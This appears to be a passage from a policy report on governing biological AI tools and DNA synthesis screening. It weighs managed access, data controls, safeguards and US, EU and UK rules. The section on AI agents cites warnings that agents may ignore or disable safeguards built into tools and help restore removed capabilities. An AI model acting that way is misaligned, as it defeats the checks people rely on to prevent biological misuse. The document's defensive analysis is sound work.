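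Registering for a level 2 tool might take a few minutes, while applying for access to a level 4 tool could delay a project much longer. Some scientists might avoid registering. One person Carter and Butchello consulted said researchers may fear that revealing their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Researchers outside the United States might also distrust a platform run by the American government.

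For developers, the main costs are computing, legal advice and staff to check users. Suppose these come to $300,000 a year for each tool. Managing access to all of the roughly 1,100 tools that the Global Risk Index found would cost about $330 million a year, while managing the 30 most dangerous would cost $9 million. At Righetti's valuation of roughly $8 million per death, the smaller programme would be worthwhile if it prevented a little more than one expected death a year, and the larger one if it prevented about 41. The cost per tool and the number 30 are invented, and the calculation leaves out lost research, but it shows how much easier a programme is to justify if it restricts only the most dangerous tools.

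There is fairly good evidence that managed access is practical. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an API but gives the weights only to non-commercial researchers. Bengio and colleagues cite another Google DeepMind tool, AlphaProteo, which only selected researchers may use.

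It is much less certain whether managed access prevents misuse. Carter and Butchello drew on six case studies and 15 further interviews, which show how organisations run such systems but not how many attackers the systems stop. Nobody is likely to have that number soon, because attempts are rare and attackers who fail do not report their attempts.

### The objection that current tools do not need it

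Rivera argues that managed access is not proportionate for current tools. Security experts have not agreed on which threats developers should guard against, so developers cannot tell which tools to restrict or whom to trust. Most academic groups could not pay for a secure service. Researchers with only API access may also be unable to train a model further or combine it with other software.

His main example is AlphaFold 3. *Nature* published the paper describing it in 2024 without the code, which the developers had withheld even from the paper's reviewers. Users could make only ten requests a day and model only certain molecules. A group of researchers complained in an open letter that nobody could properly test the claims and that others would waste time rebuilding the model. Boltz-1, an open competitor, appeared about six months later.

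The AlphaFold 3 example is a strong argument against restricting ordinary tools. Because AlphaFold 3 predicts structures, much of the research delayed by restricting it was harmless, and the delay was short. The example is a weaker argument against the four-level framework, which would let approved researchers download even a level 4 model. Some APIs also let people train a model on their own data without seeing its weights.

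Both positions support investment in hosting. Rivera expects that more dangerous tools could appear fairly soon and wants the US Department of Energy's laboratories to build computing facilities that could host them. Carter and Butchello also want funders to pay for hosting. They disagree with Rivera on whether to control access to any tool before experts have agreed on the threats. Rivera, who opposes this, is probably right about most tools. But a new model trained on unpublished experiments with dangerous pathogens could be released before experts agree, and it would then be too late to control access.

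The AlphaFold 3 case also suggests that managed access lasts longest when the developer controls the data as well as the model. Other groups can rebuild a tool fairly quickly if it depends on public data and modest computing power, but if its abilities come from experiments that nobody else has done, they have to repeat those experiments.

### Control of training data

A developer can leave dangerous data out of a model's training, or the keeper of a database can limit who receives the data.

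Leaving sensitive data out of a model's training has little effect on most users. Rivera reports that the developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left potentially concerning proteins out of the training data for its open version. Neither model became significantly worse overall, but the open version of ESM3 became much worse at predicting how well viruses would thrive. This is good evidence that excluding data weakens a sensitive ability and that the drawbacks fall mainly on people who study viruses for legitimate reasons.

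Excluding data from training is a less reliable protection after an open release, because users can train the model further. Other researchers trained Evo on data from the excluded kind of virus shortly after its release. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, commenting on the bacteriophage study, called the exclusion of human viruses commendable but partly reversible. They said it was unclear how easily and fully someone could reverse it.

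Limiting access to the data would make such retraining harder. The legal scholar Doni Bloomfield and his colleagues propose several levels of access to data that could train a model to make viruses more transmissible, more harmful, or better at escaping immunity or treatment. Scientific American compares these levels to the biosafety levels that confine work on Ebola virus to certain laboratories. Funders, journals and databases would have to apply the limits. They would preferably do so when researchers plan an experiment, because published data are as hard to recall as published weights.

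Rivera also supports narrow controls on high-risk data and recommends copying the access system of All of Us, an American health research programme. Institutions take responsibility for their researchers' conduct, and the researchers complete training, pass a test and accept a code of conduct. They describe each new project but do not have to apply again, and the programme provides computers for analysing the data. Researchers would spend some time getting such a "passport" and little afterwards.

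Even so, vaccine researchers need data on how viruses cause disease. If access to those data were restricted, wealthy laboratories could repeat the experiments, but poor ones could not afford to. The National Academies recommend that American agencies fund more public biological data suitable for AI, because good data are scarce. Agencies could make most data public and still control a small part, but they would have to decide which part before the experiments begin.

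GISAID provides some evidence that light controls such as registration need not stop research, since 38 of the models in Epoch AI's database used its data. There is no comparable evidence that registration has stopped an attacker. It is also unclear how much protection the strictest controls would provide, because, as Berke points out, scientists do not know whether a model needs data on a particular dangerous virus or could work out its features from data on many related ones. If data on related viruses are enough, controlling a few sensitive datasets will achieve less than supporters hope.

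### Safeguards built into tools

Few developers have built safeguards into their tools. Bengio and colleagues cite a figure of 3% of 375 tools, which appears to come from an earlier version of Epoch AI's database. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had safeguards, broadly defined to include filtering data, evaluating risks, refusing requests and controlling access. They also found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

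In Epoch AI's newer database, a similar share of models, 3.2%, have documented safeguards, but more than half of these are leading general-purpose models. When such models are excluded, only 1.4% of the remainder, or about 17 tools, have documented safeguards. The two databases cover different periods and selections of models, so the figures do not show a trend. Epoch AI manually checked every model recorded as having safeguards but relied on AI to read most of the other papers, so it may have missed some safeguards.

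A low percentage of tools with safeguards is not alarming in itself, because most tools do not need them. If 95% of tools were harmless and had no safeguards, the figure would be only 5% even if every dangerous tool had strong ones. The share of high-risk tools with safeguards that work would be more useful, but neither survey provides it. Epoch AI did not assess whether any safeguards were effective.

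A developer could add software that blocks dangerous requests or results, much as chatbot companies do. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) lists seven kinds of measure to develop first, including such filters and methods that make a trained model forget dangerous information. The ranking is based on how feasible and effective the measures were expected to be, so it can guide research but is not evidence that the filters work. Only about one of the 17 protected biological tools filters requests or results.

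Filters could also hinder the researchers who most need the tools, since a vaccine designer may have to ask about the same properties that would interest an attacker. Exempting approved users would help, but the developer would have to know who they are. Filters are also easy to remove from a published model. Built-in safeguards can therefore supplement managed access but not replace it.

### Weighing openness against permanence

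Open release lets other scientists check a model, find its errors and improve it, whereas a few approved reviewers may miss problems. Many journals and funders also require researchers to share their data and tools, so a developer who withholds a dangerous model may struggle to publish the work. Journals could avoid this problem by accepting models deposited on a managed platform, as long as reviewers and qualified scientists can examine them in full.

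Equity is a more difficult issue. Carter and Butchello warn that checks on applicants often favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and some of their interviewees suggested free or low-cost access and human review of applications. But publishing a model does not make it equally available, because users still need suitable computers and the skill to run it. A free online service with a simple interface could reach more scientists than a downloadable model.

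In an outbreak, researchers might need a restricted tool within hours to study a new variant or design a vaccine, and a long approval process would do harm. Platforms could avoid much of that harm by approving public health laboratories and vaccine groups in advance and by practising emergency access.

These benefits justify open release for most tools, but they seldom require releasing a dangerous one immediately. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. If the developer restricts access first, approved scientists can use the model while assessors test it, and the developer can still publish it if it proves safe.

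### When AI agents operate the tools

Biological AI tools have so far been too hard to use for most people to misuse them. A user must know which tool suits the task, prepare the data, often write code to connect several programs, and understand technical results. The Frontier Model Forum explains in its July 2026 brief that AI agents could help with each of these steps. An agent can increase the risk by letting more people use existing capabilities, even if it does not advance biology.

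NTI's spring 2026 review found that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had already made computational biology more accessible. A researcher can describe a goal, and the agent writes, runs and corrects the code. This is a great help to biologists who cannot program, but the same help would be available to someone who intends harm.

Agents do not remove the later barriers. A novice with a promising design would still need materials and a laboratory, and most novices could not complete that kind of work with the help of mid-2025 chatbots. Novices may also be unable to tell a good design from a bad one. Agents could make more difference to trained biologists who lack computing skills, but none of the 2026 trials studied this group.

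Agents might also weaken controls on the tools. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may become able to use public sources to reproduce some functions of restricted tools, or to help restore abilities that a developer removed. It also cites recent experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. If agents cut the time it takes to rebuild a restricted tool from months to weeks, managed access will protect the public for less time, and control of the underlying data will matter more.

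The companies that run the leading agents could supply some of the missing protection. They are far fewer than the developers of biological tools, and they can record which tools an agent uses, require extra approval for sensitive work and have a person review it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that monitoring an agent differs from monitoring a chatbot, because a warning sign may appear only across many steps rather than in a single request. The operators of biological platforms can also help by requiring registration, which some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought would keep out unidentified automated users.

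The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that build agents, and it describes its findings as preliminary. Its warning is plausible, but its evidence concerns early steps done on a computer, not completed attacks. Company controls also do not cover agents built on open-weight models. Assessors should therefore test high-risk tools with the best available agents, including open ones, instead of assuming that only experts will use the tools.

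### The five questions for two groups of tools

The answers differ so much between ordinary tools and the few of highest concern that one policy for both would be a mistake.

| Question | Ordinary tools | Tools of highest concern |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | Usually slight, and local at worst | Possibly an epidemic, if a tool could reliably make a human pathogen more dangerous |
| How near is the capability? | The tools exist, but most add little to an attacker's abilities | Nobody has shown it for whole human viruses, but the bacteriophage study makes it look closer |
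| Can its spread be undone? | No, but there is little harm to undo | No, once the weights or the sensitive data are public |
| Would warning come in time? | Usually, through regular reviews | Often not, if developers publish a model before anyone assesses it |
| What does restriction cost? | A great deal in total, because it would burden hundreds of groups | Less in total, but the cost falls on researchers working on vaccines and treatments |

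Monitoring is the proportionate response for ordinary tools. Developers should be free to publish them, while assessors should review the field regularly and reassess any tool that someone retrains on sensitive data or connects to a capable agent.

The case for prevention before release is strong for new tools of highest concern, even though the capability remains unproven. Funders should require an independent assessment before a group trains or publishes a model using new data on how changes to dangerous human pathogens affect their spread or severity. If the assessors cannot rule out that the model would contribute seriously to misuse, the group should offer it through managed access and keep the sensitive data under similar controls. The funder should pay for both and review the decision every year.

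Once a dangerous tool is public, governments would do better to focus on its successors and on the point where someone tries to turn a design into physical material.

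## DNA synthesis and laboratory services: checks before designs become physical

A digital design for a virus or toxin cannot hurt anyone until someone makes it, and laboratories commonly buy the DNA they need from specialist suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call DNA synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a sequence on a computer into physical genetic material. They cite Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that kept its focus on synthesis after evaluating more than 200 other physical chokepoints.

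Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace concern about the misuse of synthetic DNA to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. In 2006 a journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the order properly. Neither case involved AI, but a check at the point of sale applies equally to a genome copied from a journal and one designed by an AI model.

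The case for screening depends little on AI, as a rough calculation shows. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the yearly chance of a large human-caused outbreak at about 0.3%, or 300 expected deaths a year if each outbreak killed 100,000 people. If worldwide screening prevented a tenth of these outbreaks, it would avoid 30 expected deaths a year even without any AI uplift, a benefit of about $240 million at Righetti's valuation. If AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the yearly chance would rise to 0.7% and the benefit to $560 million. AI more than doubles the benefit in this example, but a system costing less than $240 million a year would be worthwhile either way. The one-tenth is invented, and the forecast covers every human-caused outbreak, including any that start without purchased DNA.

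### How suppliers screen

Suppliers check the customer's identity, credentials and need for the material. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends verifying everyone who receives a sensitive sequence, including the buyer and the end user.

Software also compares the order with databases of genetic sequences linked to pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. Gammack describes this review from a DNA supplier's perspective in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Most matches will be innocent because few customers intend harm, as is also true of people with chatbot accounts.

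Finally, the supplier keeps a record of the order and the decision. This helps investigators trace material after a delivery but does not prevent one.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found AI-designed sequences could escape some screening software, and that major providers have since updated their software. A law that listed specific sequences would therefore soon be out of date. Mehta and Hopkins prefer standards that specify what a screening tool must be able to detect.

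### Costs, delays and coverage

*Competitive Compliance*, a report by Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. They expect broadly similar results in the United States. At that ratio, screening would still pay for itself if the analysis had overestimated the benefits threefold. That margin is useful because the benefits depend on the likelihood of very rare attacks and are much harder to estimate than the costs.

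RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares voluntary guidance, funding conditions and a mandate. Zakaria led the study, and Sentinel Bio, which supports wider screening, commissioned it. In a separate paper, Zakaria and colleagues conclude from the British and European work that the economic case for screening can be favourable even after accounting for the concerns of suppliers and researchers.

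There is less evidence about delays. Gammack writes that screening is costly to run, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, but he gives no figures. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost "modest", but some companies skip screening to save money, which gives them an advantage over those that screen.

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because major suppliers commonly screen, while smaller ones do so inconsistently. Some companies may also screen without advertising it.

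Suppliers that screen orders may still do it badly. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which most suppliers filled sensitive orders from a fictitious organisation. The suppliers that did so included nearly all the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry group that wrote the common screening protocol. This is strong evidence that signing up to a voluntary protocol is not enough and that regulators should test suppliers with realistic orders.

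### The rules in late 2026

The main rules and proposals differ mostly in whom they bind. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.)

| Place | Measure | Who would have to screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists | Issued 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Gene synthesis providers in general | Introduced in the Senate on 29 January 2026, not yet law |
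| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU | Proposed 16 December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | Published 8 October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

US policy on DNA synthesis screening began with voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding, so grant holders would have to buy from suppliers that met certain standards. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives planned start dates of April 2025 for the first stage and 13 October 2026 for a stricter one. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they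 took 18 months. Suppliers had to prepare without knowing which rules would apply. Eleven days before the stricter stage was due, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance meant to explain it.

Safeguards can take years to enforce even when both parties support them and much of the industry already uses them. In this case, full enforcement in October 2027 would come 29 months after the May 2025 order.

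NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a replacement policy that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and software by trying to get past them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

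The policy's main weakness is that an attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. About a quarter of legitimate American research on human pathogens also has no federal funding. A future administration could rewrite the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, 王 (2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST's funding is secure.

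Congress could close the gap. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants sponsors to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Both bills lapse unless lawmakers pass them before that Congress meets in January 2027. California legislators introduced a state bill in February 2026, but Gammack points out that customers could easily avoid a patchwork of state rules.

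The EU's proposal goes further than current American policy because its rules would apply regardless of who funds the buyer. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Suppliers would also have to report suspicious transactions.

Britain has similar expectations but no means of enforcing them. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* points to existing criminal law, including controls on dangerous pathogens that extend to some of their genetic material. Those laws can punish someone who misuses an order, but they do not require suppliers to screen orders. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had been invited to present its cost–benefit analysis to officials, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).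 The science department has also commissioned a survey with RAND Europe of how screening works in practice.

### AI companies ask for rules on DNA suppliers

On 3 June 2026, a broad group of scientists, technologists and security experts published an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. It asked American legislators to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. The signatories included former White House officials, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

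The AI companies have an interest in this request, because they might face less pressure to restrict their own products if governments came to see screening as the solution. ChinaTalk observes that the burden would fall mainly on synthesis companies, not on model developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) similarly notes that the November policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological AI tools.

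The companies' interest is a reason to check the argument, but the argument holds up without their support. Experts proposed screening long before chatbots existed, and major suppliers that would bear the cost have endorsed laws covering the whole American market. These suppliers have their own motive, since a mandate would stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping checks. Anthropic also proposed duties for leading AI developers in the same month. Lawmakers can accept the letter's proposal without treating it as a substitute for safeguards on AI models, especially since screening can't stop a model from helping with design.

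### Desktop machines and remote laboratories

Desktop synthesis machines let a laboratory make its own DNA, so checks on mail orders don't cover it. Under the new American policy, federally funded buyers may acquire these machines only from certified suppliers, and the machines must not run any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised. According to NTI, limited offline use is possible under conditions that NIST has checked. The EU proposal would also require the machines to include screening functions, while Britain's guidance covers them but is voluntary.

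The American rule applies to new machines. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require them to.

Desktop DNA synthesizers are somewhat like open model weights, because a seller cannot easily add a safeguard after the sale. A rule on new machines is therefore worth adopting while there are still few of them. As a hypothetical example, if manufacturers sell 200 unprotected machines a year and each lasts ten years, every year of delay adds 2,000 machine-years of unscreened use. Unlike downloaded models, the machines eventually wear out, so the gap in screening would shrink over time.

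When a cloud laboratory runs experiments for remote customers, it buys the materials itself, so the supplier may not know whose project they are for. This makes it more important to check end users, as ASPR recommends. But a rule about buying DNA does not cover the work that follows. Neither NTI nor the Congressional Research Service describes any duty under the November policy for a laboratory to vet the experiments it runs for these customers.

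Like DNA suppliers, remote laboratories could verify customers, have a specialist review unusual projects, and keep records. They would often have more information to assess, since a supplier may see only one order while a laboratory sees a series of experiments. But software would have no equivalent of a sequence database to check experiments against, so reviewers would have to rely more on judgement and might treat similar customers differently.

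A proportionate approach would require customer checks and records now, because they are fairly cheap and need no agreed list of dangerous experiments. Compulsory approval of individual projects could wait for a trigger, such as an independent test showing that a laboratory can complete sensitive work without trained supervision. For now, the staff who oversee experiments may notice something wrong, but the case for formal review will strengthen as machines take over their work.

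### The American policy on high-risk research

Research oversight adds a check on what scientists plan to do to the screening of synthesis purchases. In July 2026 the White House released a policy on high-risk life sciences research, including "dangerous gain-of-function" work, in which scientists give a pathogen new or greater abilities that could cause serious harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* describes the policy as shifting the focus from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. Scientists, their institutions and federal agencies must identify and assess the riskiest projects before the government awards any money.

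According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies if scientists plan to create or modify an agent that meets the definition of dangerous gain of function, even when the idea came from a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

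For most computer work, it makes sense to wait and check designs just before they become physical. Scientists can explore thousands of designs without endangering anyone, and reviewing each one would make it harder to spot the few that matter. These checks also cover AI-designed agents without requiring officials to prove that AI provided uplift.

The policy's weak point is model release, because a group could publish the weights without planning a laboratory experiment. The policy therefore does not replace pre-release assessment of the few biological AI tools of highest concern. It also works through federal funding, so it has the same gap as synthesis screening.

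### Orders that move to suppliers without checks

Critics of national rules point out that customers can order from abroad. Zakaria and colleagues argue that attackers need not defeat a screening system if they can bypass it, and that suppliers without checks may attract business with lower prices and faster delivery. ChinaTalk estimates that China, which has no national screening rule, has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers.

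The size of the American market should limit this problem, because a foreign supplier that wanted American business would have to screen its orders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30–40% of worldwide purchases, and suggest that rules on selling to them could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have already joined the IGSC and say that they screen orders. The effect would be weaker if a supplier screened only its American orders, so NTI wants the law to cover sales to foreign customers too. ChinaTalk recommends adding screening to the AI talks between the United States and China, since neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

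Complete coverage is unlikely, but partial coverage can still be useful. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, screening would stop 72% of dangerous orders sent to randomly chosen suppliers (0.8 × 0.9).

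Someone who knew which suppliers did not screen orders could avoid the checks. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure where an order might get through. That goal conflicts with the public's interest in knowing how well screening works. Governments could publish overall coverage and test results while keeping the names of weak suppliers confidential.

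Partial coverage is more valuable when suppliers report refused orders to a common authority. With the same figures, an attacker who approached three suppliers at random would have a 98% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.28³). Reporting that refusal can start an investigation before a later purchase succeeds, whereas if the supplier only cancels the order, the attacker may try again.

### Small laboratories and small suppliers

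The new rules will affect some institutions more than others. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the American policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. A large university can spread that work across a department, but a small institute may have only one part-time officer. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so cautious administrators may add checks that the policy does not require.

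Small suppliers face a similar problem because part of the cost of screening is fixed. If software and a trained reviewer cost $50,000 a year, a supplier with 100,000 annual orders pays 50 cents per order, while one with 1,000 pays $50. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies could benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Franz and colleagues reply that free, open-source tools have greatly reduced the cost, and that one standard for everyone would make competition fairer. A mandate is compatible with both points if the government keeps a free tool up to date and helps small suppliers with difficult cases.

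In poorer countries, a lack of rules may be a bigger obstacle to screening than opposition to them. Zakaria and colleagues cite interviews in 15 African countries, which found that researchers met little or no screening from their suppliers, largely because few of the countries had clear regulations. Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting with basic checks and tightening them over time, because suppliers may give up if the first standard is too demanding. A similar approach for legitimate buyers would be to approve established laboratories in advance and give newer ones a quick way to prove their identity, such as a reference from a recognised institution.

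### The risk of false confidence

Gronvall argues that DNA synthesis screening is necessary but only one measure among many, partly because scientists can alter pathogens without making their DNA from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. Later checks are also unreliable. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it.

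Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening can satisfy auditors without providing much protection if regulators have no validated way to measure what screening tools detect. However, they think NIST's methods are now good enough to support wider requirements. The test with the fictitious customer suggests that regulators should examine the whole process, including the software and the staff who approve orders. They should also repeat such tests as AI design tools improve.

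The risk that screening creates false confidence is a reason to keep the other defences, including the rest of RAND's nine measures and managed access to the most dangerous tools, but a weak reason to delay screening. Even imperfect screening adds protection as long as governments do not weaken the other defences because of it.

### The five questions for synthesis and laboratory services

The most severe harm that screening could prevent is an epidemic. Laboratories have been able to build a virus from synthetic DNA for more than 20 years, and AI may increase the number of people able to misuse that capability. Suppliers cannot count on recovering DNA after shipping it, and a synthesis machine sold without safeguards may stay in use for years.

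Waiting for a warning would also be risky. The first clear sign that a dangerous order got through might be an outbreak, and the American experience suggests that even a popular rule takes more than two years to come fully into force. Restrictions are a relatively small burden, because most customers need only establish who they are and most orders do not raise concern. But the evidence on delays is poor, so regulators should require suppliers to report how long they delay legitimate orders and how many they wrongly refuse.

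These answers support preventive checks now on DNA suppliers and new desktop synthesis machines, whoever is paying. American and European lawmakers should make screening compulsory across their markets, and Britain should turn its guidance into law. Remote laboratories should verify customers and keep records, while governments should monitor how much work these laboratories can do without skilled staff. Purely computational research should remain mostly free of these rules, except where a group plans to release one of the few models or datasets that could contribute to an epidemic.
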